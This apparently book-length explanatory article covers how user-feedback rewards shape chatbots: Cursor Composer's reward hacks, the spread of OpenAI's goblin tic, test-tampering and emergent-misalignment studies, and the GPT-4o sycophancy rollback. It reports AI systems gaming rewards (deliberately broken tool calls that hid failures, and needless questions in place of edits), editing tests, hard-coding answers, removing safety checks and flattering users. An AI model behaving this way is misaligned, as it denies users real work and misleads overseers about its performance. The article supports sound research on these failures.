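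In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current model, which avoids some of the problems with stored ratings from an older model.

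In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on measures that matter to users, but the measures resemble the rewards used in training. Cursor gives no margins of error or independent measure of code quality. The share of edits that stay in the code can also rise if the model attempts fewer difficult edits.

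Composer learned two strategies for avoiding bad feedback. One exploited a data-cleaning rule. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a valid format, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, so the failure never counted against it.

Training can favour broken calls when they cause an example to be discarded. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. A discarded example causes no update, so nothing makes broken calls less likely, and their probability can rise as the probability of honest attempts falls.

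The recorded success rate then rises while the model completes fewer tasks. If 80 of 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and the other 20 are hard, with a 20% success rate, a model that tries them all completes 76. If it instead breaks its tool call on every hard task, it completes 72, but the success rate in the remaining data rises from 76% to 90%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

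The other strategy was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

Rewards based on user feedback discouraged Meta's chatbots from asking questions but encouraged questions at Cursor, because the two systems treat responses without feedback differently. Counting a lack of feedback as negative penalises questions. But if a lack of feedback is neutral and a poor answer is penalised, a model learns to ask questions when it might fail.

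Declining to act can also be the right choice. Cursor reports that an earlier round of training on user behaviour led its autocomplete model, Tab, to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that users accepted about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with fewer interruptions. Composer's fall in editing, by contrast, meant that users got less of the work they had asked for.

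### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulated tests, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and processes feedback. They argue that it is also more likely to be caught, because people with work to do will complain when the model cheats. The researchers therefore treat each hack as a bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must make the model better.

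Both of Cursor's hacks violated that condition, which is the point in dispute. The hacks also don't show that users are good at exposing them. Cursor says its own monitoring caught the excess clarifying questions. The broken tool calls exploited missing data, so even an annoyed user's response couldn't have counted against them. Users' complaints help only if the system records them and connects them with the right behaviour.

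The argument is more convincing for code than for most uses of a chatbot. Programmers can run an edit and will remove it if it fails, so an edit that persists is better evidence than a thumbs-up based on first impressions. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, while a security hole or code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for months. The evaluators in the 2024 experiment also accepted faulty programs, even when they could run tests. In therapy conversations, the users who received the worst advice were the ones who welcomed it, so they had no reason to complain.

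Cursor also found unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic coding tasks. But training with real users avoids the errors that come from simulating people badly, and it can reveal faults that a fixed set of tests would miss.

Frequent releases let a company correct such faults quickly, but they can also hide a gradual decline. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 in a week. If each made 1% fewer edits than the one before, the change would be hard to see in any single comparison, but the editing rate would fall by 29% over the week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would make the decline easier to detect.

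## How a rewarded habit spreads

Small changes in a model's behaviour can build up from one version to the next, even in contexts where no reward favours them. OpenAI described such a case in April 2026, when it traced a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to the training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward came from an objective for that personality, not from user ratings, but the case is relevant to ratings because training reinforces a rewarded feature in the same way wherever the reward comes from.

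### One set of weights for every prompt

In the exponential formula, each prompt has its own solution, so a reward that applies to one kind of prompt changes nothing elsewhere. A real network can't keep prompts apart like this because it uses the same parameters, or weights, for all of them. After a small training step of size η on a response y to a prompt x, the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by about

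η (R − b) × [∇ log p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y′ | x′)].

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. The sum is large and positive when the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way, and close to zero when they depend on different ones.

Suppose the logit for "goblin" is the sum of a shared part, which applies to every prompt, and a Nerdy part, which applies only in the Nerdy setting. A training step in that setting raises both parts equally. If the total rises by 2, each part rises by 1, so the odds of the word rise by a factor of 7.4 in the Nerdy setting and 2.7 everywhere else.

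Little reduces the shared part unless another reward penalises the word. The KL penalty hardly helps, because raising a word from 0.1% of responses to 0.3% produces a KL divergence of only about 0.0013, compared with 0.64 for choosing the best of four responses.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI then checked the model for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurring expressions or patterns only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

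Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. When a user chose the Nerdy personality, the model received a system prompt (instructions it reads before the conversation) that called for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

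The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but the rise from release to release made OpenAI suspect that training was also a cause. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality consistently favoured the creature words, and gave higher scores to the responses containing them in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

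Comparing responses to the same task controls for the task's subject. A fantasy game, for example, brings up goblins and might score well for other reasons. The comparison subtracts the average reward of responses without the word "goblin" from the average reward of responses with it. This difference determines whether weak optimisation makes a feature more common. Making the comparison separately for each reward shows which one is responsible.

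The audit doesn't establish that the reward responded to the words themselves. OpenAI meant to reward playfulness, and playful answers may mention goblins more often, so answers containing "goblin" could have scored higher only because they were more playful. Replacing each "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI describes no such test.

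OpenAI had applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. In the two-part example, this would mean that almost all the learning had occurred in the shared part of the logit. OpenAI concludes that the Nerdy training caused the wider habit. The evidence is consistent with this, but OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested it more directly.

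### The model's own words as training data

Shared weights explain how a habit can move between settings within one model. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry it into later training:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain "goblin".
3. The update makes everything in those responses more likely, so the word appears more often in the model's next practice responses.
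4. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text.
5. The model trained on these examples uses the word even more readily.

Imitation alone would only preserve the habit, since a model trained on an unselected sample of its own responses uses the word "goblin" about as often as before. The word spreads only if some step favours responses that contain it. If those responses are 1.5 times as likely as others to get into the training data, and the word is rare at first, five rounds of selection and imitation make it about 7.6 times as common.

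Reusing a model's responses as training data can also spread a word from one setting to others. If a developer trained a model on a representative sample of ChatGPT's responses with the personality prompts deleted, the model would learn to use "goblin" at the average rate for all settings. By OpenAI's figures, that average was about three times the rate outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI doesn't say whether its fine-tuning data kept the prompts.

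This loop helps explain why GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never came with a Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words.

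A search of the data also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, so a filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed part of the problem. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex not to mention animals or creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the references but does not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back.

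### From one cheat to others

Extra goblins do little harm. It would be more serious if training on one kind of bad behaviour also produced others.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also started from a flaw in reused model outputs. The models in this study had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They wrote their solution in one file, and a second file tested it. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the test or the puzzle itself. The researchers collected about 15,600 passing solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Only 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats.

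Other models learned to imitate the solutions and at first hardly ever cheated. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing the test. After this, one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable token, and on 85% with ordinary sampling. It didn't learn to cheat when the researchers skipped the imitation stage or removed the bad examples from it. A Llama model of similar size almost never cheated, even after seeing the bad examples.

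The researchers next gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from a public benchmark. Among Qwen's solutions that passed the visible tests, an AI monitor flagged 38% as cheating, up from 3% before the training. For a related model specialised in code, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The monitor's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so these figures are approximate. The models cheated by writing the expected answers into their code, a different method from the puzzles, where Qwen had rewritten the test. They seem to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests rather than a single trick.

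Both tasks still involved code and tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in behavior unrelated to the training task. Betley and colleagues had found that a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang's team at OpenAI produced this effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in one area, such as health, law or car maintenance. The reward was a single number, as a rating is, and did not describe malice. The researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented.

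Cheating on real programming tasks had a narrower effect. One model learned to tamper with tests in about 80% of its attempts, while the same model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Neither version gave a malicious answer to any of 44 prompts meant to elicit one. But the cheating version was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and more likely to remove safety checks that blocked its task.

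To explain the broader cases, the researchers looked for components of the model's internal activity that had grown stronger. One corresponded to a "toxic persona", a kind of character found in the text the model first learned from. Strengthening this component made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. On this account, rewarding bad advice makes the persona more active, so the model also shows the persona's other traits. The damage can be easy to undo, since training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

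Training on innocent-looking data can also cause broader misbehavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. It adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, the researchers trained a model on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French.

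The same idea worked on broader changes. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from examples of insecure code, reward hacks and odd tastes, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour in those examples.

The likely reason is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. In imitation training, the push on a token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 95%, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

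Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this explanation. In four of five experiments, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to give better protection (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90). In the other, no instruction brought out the behaviour beforehand, so the researchers couldn't use this rule to choose among them.

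The method even worked when Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on cheats, which were programs with hard-coded answers. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, probably because the examples still taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

Another of their experiments, closer to the problem with ratings, trained a small model on conversations in which users proposed solutions to maths problems and were always right. The model learned to agree with users, and kept agreeing when they were wrong. Telling it during training to assume the user was correct reduced this sycophancy with most wordings, but changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" removed much of the benefit. Asking for praise during training made the model praise users less later, but mostly didn't stop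 it from agreeing with their mistakes.

This also suggests why the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present. The prompt asked for playfulness but didn't mention creatures, so goblins would still have been unexpected. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a prompt about writing code gave no protection unless it mentioned the errors in the code.

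Developers can't choose such an instruction until they know what they want to prevent. The protection may also weaken with longer training, and other prompts can still bring the behaviour out. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a specially trained new word. On one set of Python tasks, leakage (the behaviour that remains without the word) ranged from 0.044 to 0.137 across four trained words. Repeat runs with the same word differed by only 0.014.

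Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning and nearly eliminated cheating at test time. However, the share of puzzles the model solved without cheating fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheats from the imitation data worked better. The model then cheated almost never and solved about 78% of puzzles, but this method requires a reliable way to recognise a cheat. None of these experiments used ratings from real users.

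### Why good behaviour often spreads less

Good habits do not always spread as easily as bad ones. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of the company's model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic reports that training on situations similar to those in a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents improved the test results but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did improve behaviour in very different situations.

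Part of the contrast comes from judging good and bad habits by different standards. A bad habit that goes from 0% to 5% of responses in a new setting counts as spreading, but a good habit that appears in 80% of new settings may still count as generalising poorly. The cheating Qwen model could be described either way, since it also cheated on new problems, but much less than on the puzzles.

How far a rewarded habit spreads may also depend on what the model already associates with the training examples. If the examples fit a narrow rule, such as how to behave in one recognisable kind of test, training can change the model's behaviour only there. If they fit a character or principle that the model connects with many situations, the change will be broader. Emergent misalignment and Anthropic's stories would then work in the same way, except that the examples fit a bad character in the first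 case and a good one in the second.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that when a model has been trained on documents linking two behaviours to the same character, further training on one behaviour can bring out the other. Neither experiment used ratings, but a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user approved, so a model trained on ratings has to generalise from whatever associations it already has.

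### Words and attitudes

OpenAI could trace the goblins because a text search finds every use of the word. The company could count mentions by setting, split responses to the same task into two groups and filter the training data. Even so, finding the cause took from November until after the launch of GPT-5.4. Counting also needs some judgement, because some mentions, such as those of frogs, were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends comparing a model's usage with text written for similar purposes and readers.

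An attitude such as flattery has no fixed wording, so a developer needs a classifier to find it, and the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of flattering responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If flattery rose from 1% of responses to 2.75%, the same 175% increase as for "goblin", the flagged share would rise from 5.9% to 7.3%, an increase of only about 25%. Filtering the training data with this classifier would leave a tenth of the flattery in place and remove many good responses. The right amount of warmth also depends on the conversation, so there is no obvious baseline.

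The original complaint about GPT-5.1 was that its manner was overfamiliar. OpenAI's account explains the origin of the goblins but not of the overfamiliarity.

A habit learned from ratings may be even harder to trace. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward used in one small setting because they were 78 times as common there. A reward based on user ratings can apply across the whole product, and if a flattering tone increased everywhere at once, there would be no such contrast to help identify the cause.

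## Checking a model with the ratings it was trained on

A company can still catch a spreading habit by testing a new version before release, but it may miss it if the test relies on the same ratings as the training. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It tried the update on a small group of users and looked at the same kind of ratings. The update did well, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

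### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Complaints started right away, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

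By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but left the model's weights unchanged. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that prompting can't easily undo sycophancy once training has built it into the weights (The Decoder, 2025). On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and paying users followed on 29 April.

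The previous version was also sycophantic. OpenAI internally called the update HH and the version before it, from late March, GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further than GG because it would have lost that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

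### OpenAI's account of the cause

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer review of 2 May was more cautious. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations) and newer data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so the new reward had "likely" amplified the shift.

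A small calculation shows how changes that seem harmless alone can do this. Suppose that half of the starting model's responses are flattering, and the primary reward gives flattery a penalty of 0.10. Each of three changes then shifts the balance by 0.04 in favour of flattery. The exponential formula at β = 10 gives these results:

| Changes included | Net reward for flattery | Flattering responses after training |
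|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 27% |
| One | −0.06 | 35% |
| Two | −0.02 | 45% |
| All three | +0.02 | 55% |

Training with any one of the three changes still makes flattery rarer than in the starting model, but training with all three makes it more common. OpenAI says it often tests minor adjustments separately before combining them in one model, so it needs to test the combination for sycophancy as well.

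The review doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the update without the thumbs reward, which would have separated the reward's effect from those of the memory and data changes. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked, but they don't describe an experiment that would rule out the other changes as causes.

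The earlier version, GG, was already sycophantic, and by OpenAI's account the thumbs reward arrived only with the next update. This is some evidence that the new reward was not the only cause. But it is unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's longer review, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since the company had collected them for years. Earlier versions may have used ratings less directly, for example to choose training examples.

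### Why the checks failed

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
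| Hands-on testing | Whether experienced staff thought the model behaved well | Some said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two responses, and usage | Users liked it and were likelier to return each day |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who is using it in good faith. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so measuring it before release was possible.

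OpenAI and the reporters disagree about how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A member of that team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

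Users liked the update in the A/B test but mocked it a few days later. One possible reason is that the critics weren't typical, since the reporters describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Another is that people in the test saw only their own conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT calls brilliant may take the compliment seriously, but it means much less once people compare conversations and find that ChatGPT calls everyone brilliant. Flattery can also become tiresome with repetition, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI didn't publish the results of the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how long the test lasted.

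### When a test and a reward share an error

An A/B test on live users can seem independent of training because it involves new conversations and real people. But if the test counts the same kind of approval that the reward was based on, anything that earns undeserved approval in training will also earn it in the test:

measured gain = gain from better responses + gain from flattery.

Suppose a new version gives slightly worse answers, which lowers its thumbs-up rate by 2 percentage points, but flatters users more, which raises the rate by 5 points. The test records a 3-point improvement. Testing the new version on more users wouldn't separate those 3 points into a loss of 2 and a gain of 5.

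The effect on a release decision can be worked out in the same way as the value of a single thumbs-up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new version is too flattering. An A/B test based on approval passes 80% of sound versions and 95% of flattering ones, because users enjoy flattery. The chance that a version is too flattering, given that it passed, is then

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) = 23%.

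Passing the test makes it slightly more likely that the model has the fault. If the model had instead passed a test for flattery, one that 90% of sound versions and 20% of flattering versions pass, the chance would have fallen to 5%.

The A/B test also helped OpenAI choose which version to release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users, and HH stood out. This is similar to best-of-n selection, but with whole models instead of responses. If some candidates got more approval because they flattered more, the selection favoured flattery, as training already had.

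A test that uses actual ratings instead of predicted ones can still catch a user-signal model's mistakes, such as a high score for untimely farewells, but it can't reveal when people approve of something that is bad for them. Using Meta's heart model to decide on a release would be a weaker test, because its predictions would repeat both the users' mistakes and its own. A separate measure helps, as when live usage exposed the failure of version 12 of Meta's AI characters.

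OpenAI's A/B test measured usage as well as ratings, and HH did well on both. But flattery can raise both, because people may come back to a chatbot that praises them. OpenAI and researchers at MIT had already analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them, but it does mean that high usage isn't reliable evidence that a chatbot is good for its users. OpenAI argues that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", which is surely true for many of them.

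Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, as they did with the simulated gameable users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test with 10,000 users. Even if a new version seriously harmed all seven, the average thumbs-up rate would barely change.

The testers' impressions were less likely to share the error, because Model Behavior was judging ChatGPT's manner and its members could compare many conversations. A company needn't block every release that a few employees dislike, since testers have their own tastes and may object to changes that help users. But when testers disagree with user data, the number of users on one side is a poor guide to who is right, because thousands of users may share a liking for flattery, and their ratings would then not be independent checks for it.

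### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain the known limitations of each update. It planned to test some models first with users who volunteered to give feedback. These volunteers could give detailed comments, but they are self-selected, like the people who rate responses.

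OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback in training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people a month later whether some advice had worked would add information they didn't have when they first rated it. Counting how often they return wouldn't add this information, and HH had done well on daily returns. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully dealing with sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

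In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that reviews technology for children, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to feelings of addiction to chatbots. These results are encouraging for people in distress, but they are weaker evidence about everyday flattery, such as praise for a weak business plan.

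Counting agreement is a cruder way to measure sycophancy. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio doesn't measure how often "yes" was the wrong answer. The complaint also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined the chat logs of a man ChatGPT had convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with the man in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is stronger evidence of sycophancy because the breakthrough wasn't real, but it comes from a single conversation that drew attention because it went so badly.

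Usage remained important to the company. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal by making its product more useful, but the goal also gives managers a reason to release a version like HH. The promise to block bad behaviour therefore matters most when usage figures look good.

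### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, set for 13 February 2026, it explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports.

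GPT-4o's retirement led to an organised protest. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (#keep4o movement, 2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would remain available. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that other users tried to build their own versions.

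A taste for flattery doesn't fully explain this loyalty. People had also used GPT-4o for creative work, and a warm manner can be welcome without being dishonest. But the protest shows why user feedback is hard to interpret. In April 2025, the most vocal users wanted a less flattering ChatGPT, and that August, the most vocal users wanted GPT-4o back, though they may have been different people. A company that follows whichever group is complaining could make its model colder after one release and warmer after the next.

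OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, improving their personality and support for creative work and adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, though OpenAI hasn't said that this feedback caused the problem. If people can choose a tone, one group's preference needn't set the default for everyone, but this doesn't protect someone who chooses a warm tone and then needs to hear bad news. In the retirement announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward, or how much weight they have.

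### Lawsuits and investigations

Several lawsuits argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. Florida, which sued in June 2026, calls sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". The state alleges that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) was filed the same month over the suicide of a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. It also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users engaged, and that the April 2025 update made the model's sycophancy worse.

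OpenAI says the sycophancy was unintended. The reported decision to release HH suggests a possibility between intent and accident. If training rewards approval and managers then choose the version that users like most and return to most often, the company can end up with a flattering model without anyone having asked for one. OpenAI would still be responsible for the choice, especially if its own staff had warned about sycophancy. The courts will have to decide what the company intended and what it should have foreseen.

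In the Carrier case, one of the complaint's examples of sycophancy is a reply from 21 April 2025, three days before the update's rollout began, in which GPT-4o took the young woman's side in a family quarrel. She died in early July, more than two months after the rollback. Unless she was in an early test, the April reply didn't come from HH. The example fits the report that GG was already sycophantic. If that report is right, withdrawing HH didn't solve the problem.

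On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly claim OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite the sycophancy of some models and the way the models mimic human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people and that no system can be perfect. Many of the private lawsuits are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California.

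In June 2026, New York's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the investigation involves several states and that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

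*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, links New York's request to the use of ratings. It says OpenAI's own analysis attributed the April 2025 problem to a reward based on user approval, which had weakened the model's main controls on accuracy. This goes further than OpenAI, which wrote that several changes had together weakened its primary reward and didn't describe that reward as a control on accuracy. Internal records of the training runs and the A/B test could show how much the ratings contributed.

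## Feedback that shows which part was good

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It gave each response a single number, so it couldn't show whether users liked a response for its correct answer or for the compliment that came with it. Newer training methods use feedback about a particular part of a response, such as a hint about one mistake, a score for each sentence or the user's next message. These methods often beat a single score in tests, but many of the tests used feedback more reliable than users' ratings.

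### A hint at the faulty turn

Cursor used one of these methods to train Composer 2.5, the coding model it released in May 2026. Composer works through a task in turns, calling tools that search, read or edit files.

When a turn could have gone better, Cursor writes a short hint and inserts it into the model's context at that point. The model with the hint serves as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning still applies the final reward to the whole attempt. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation, or self-distillation when the teacher is the same model with extra information.

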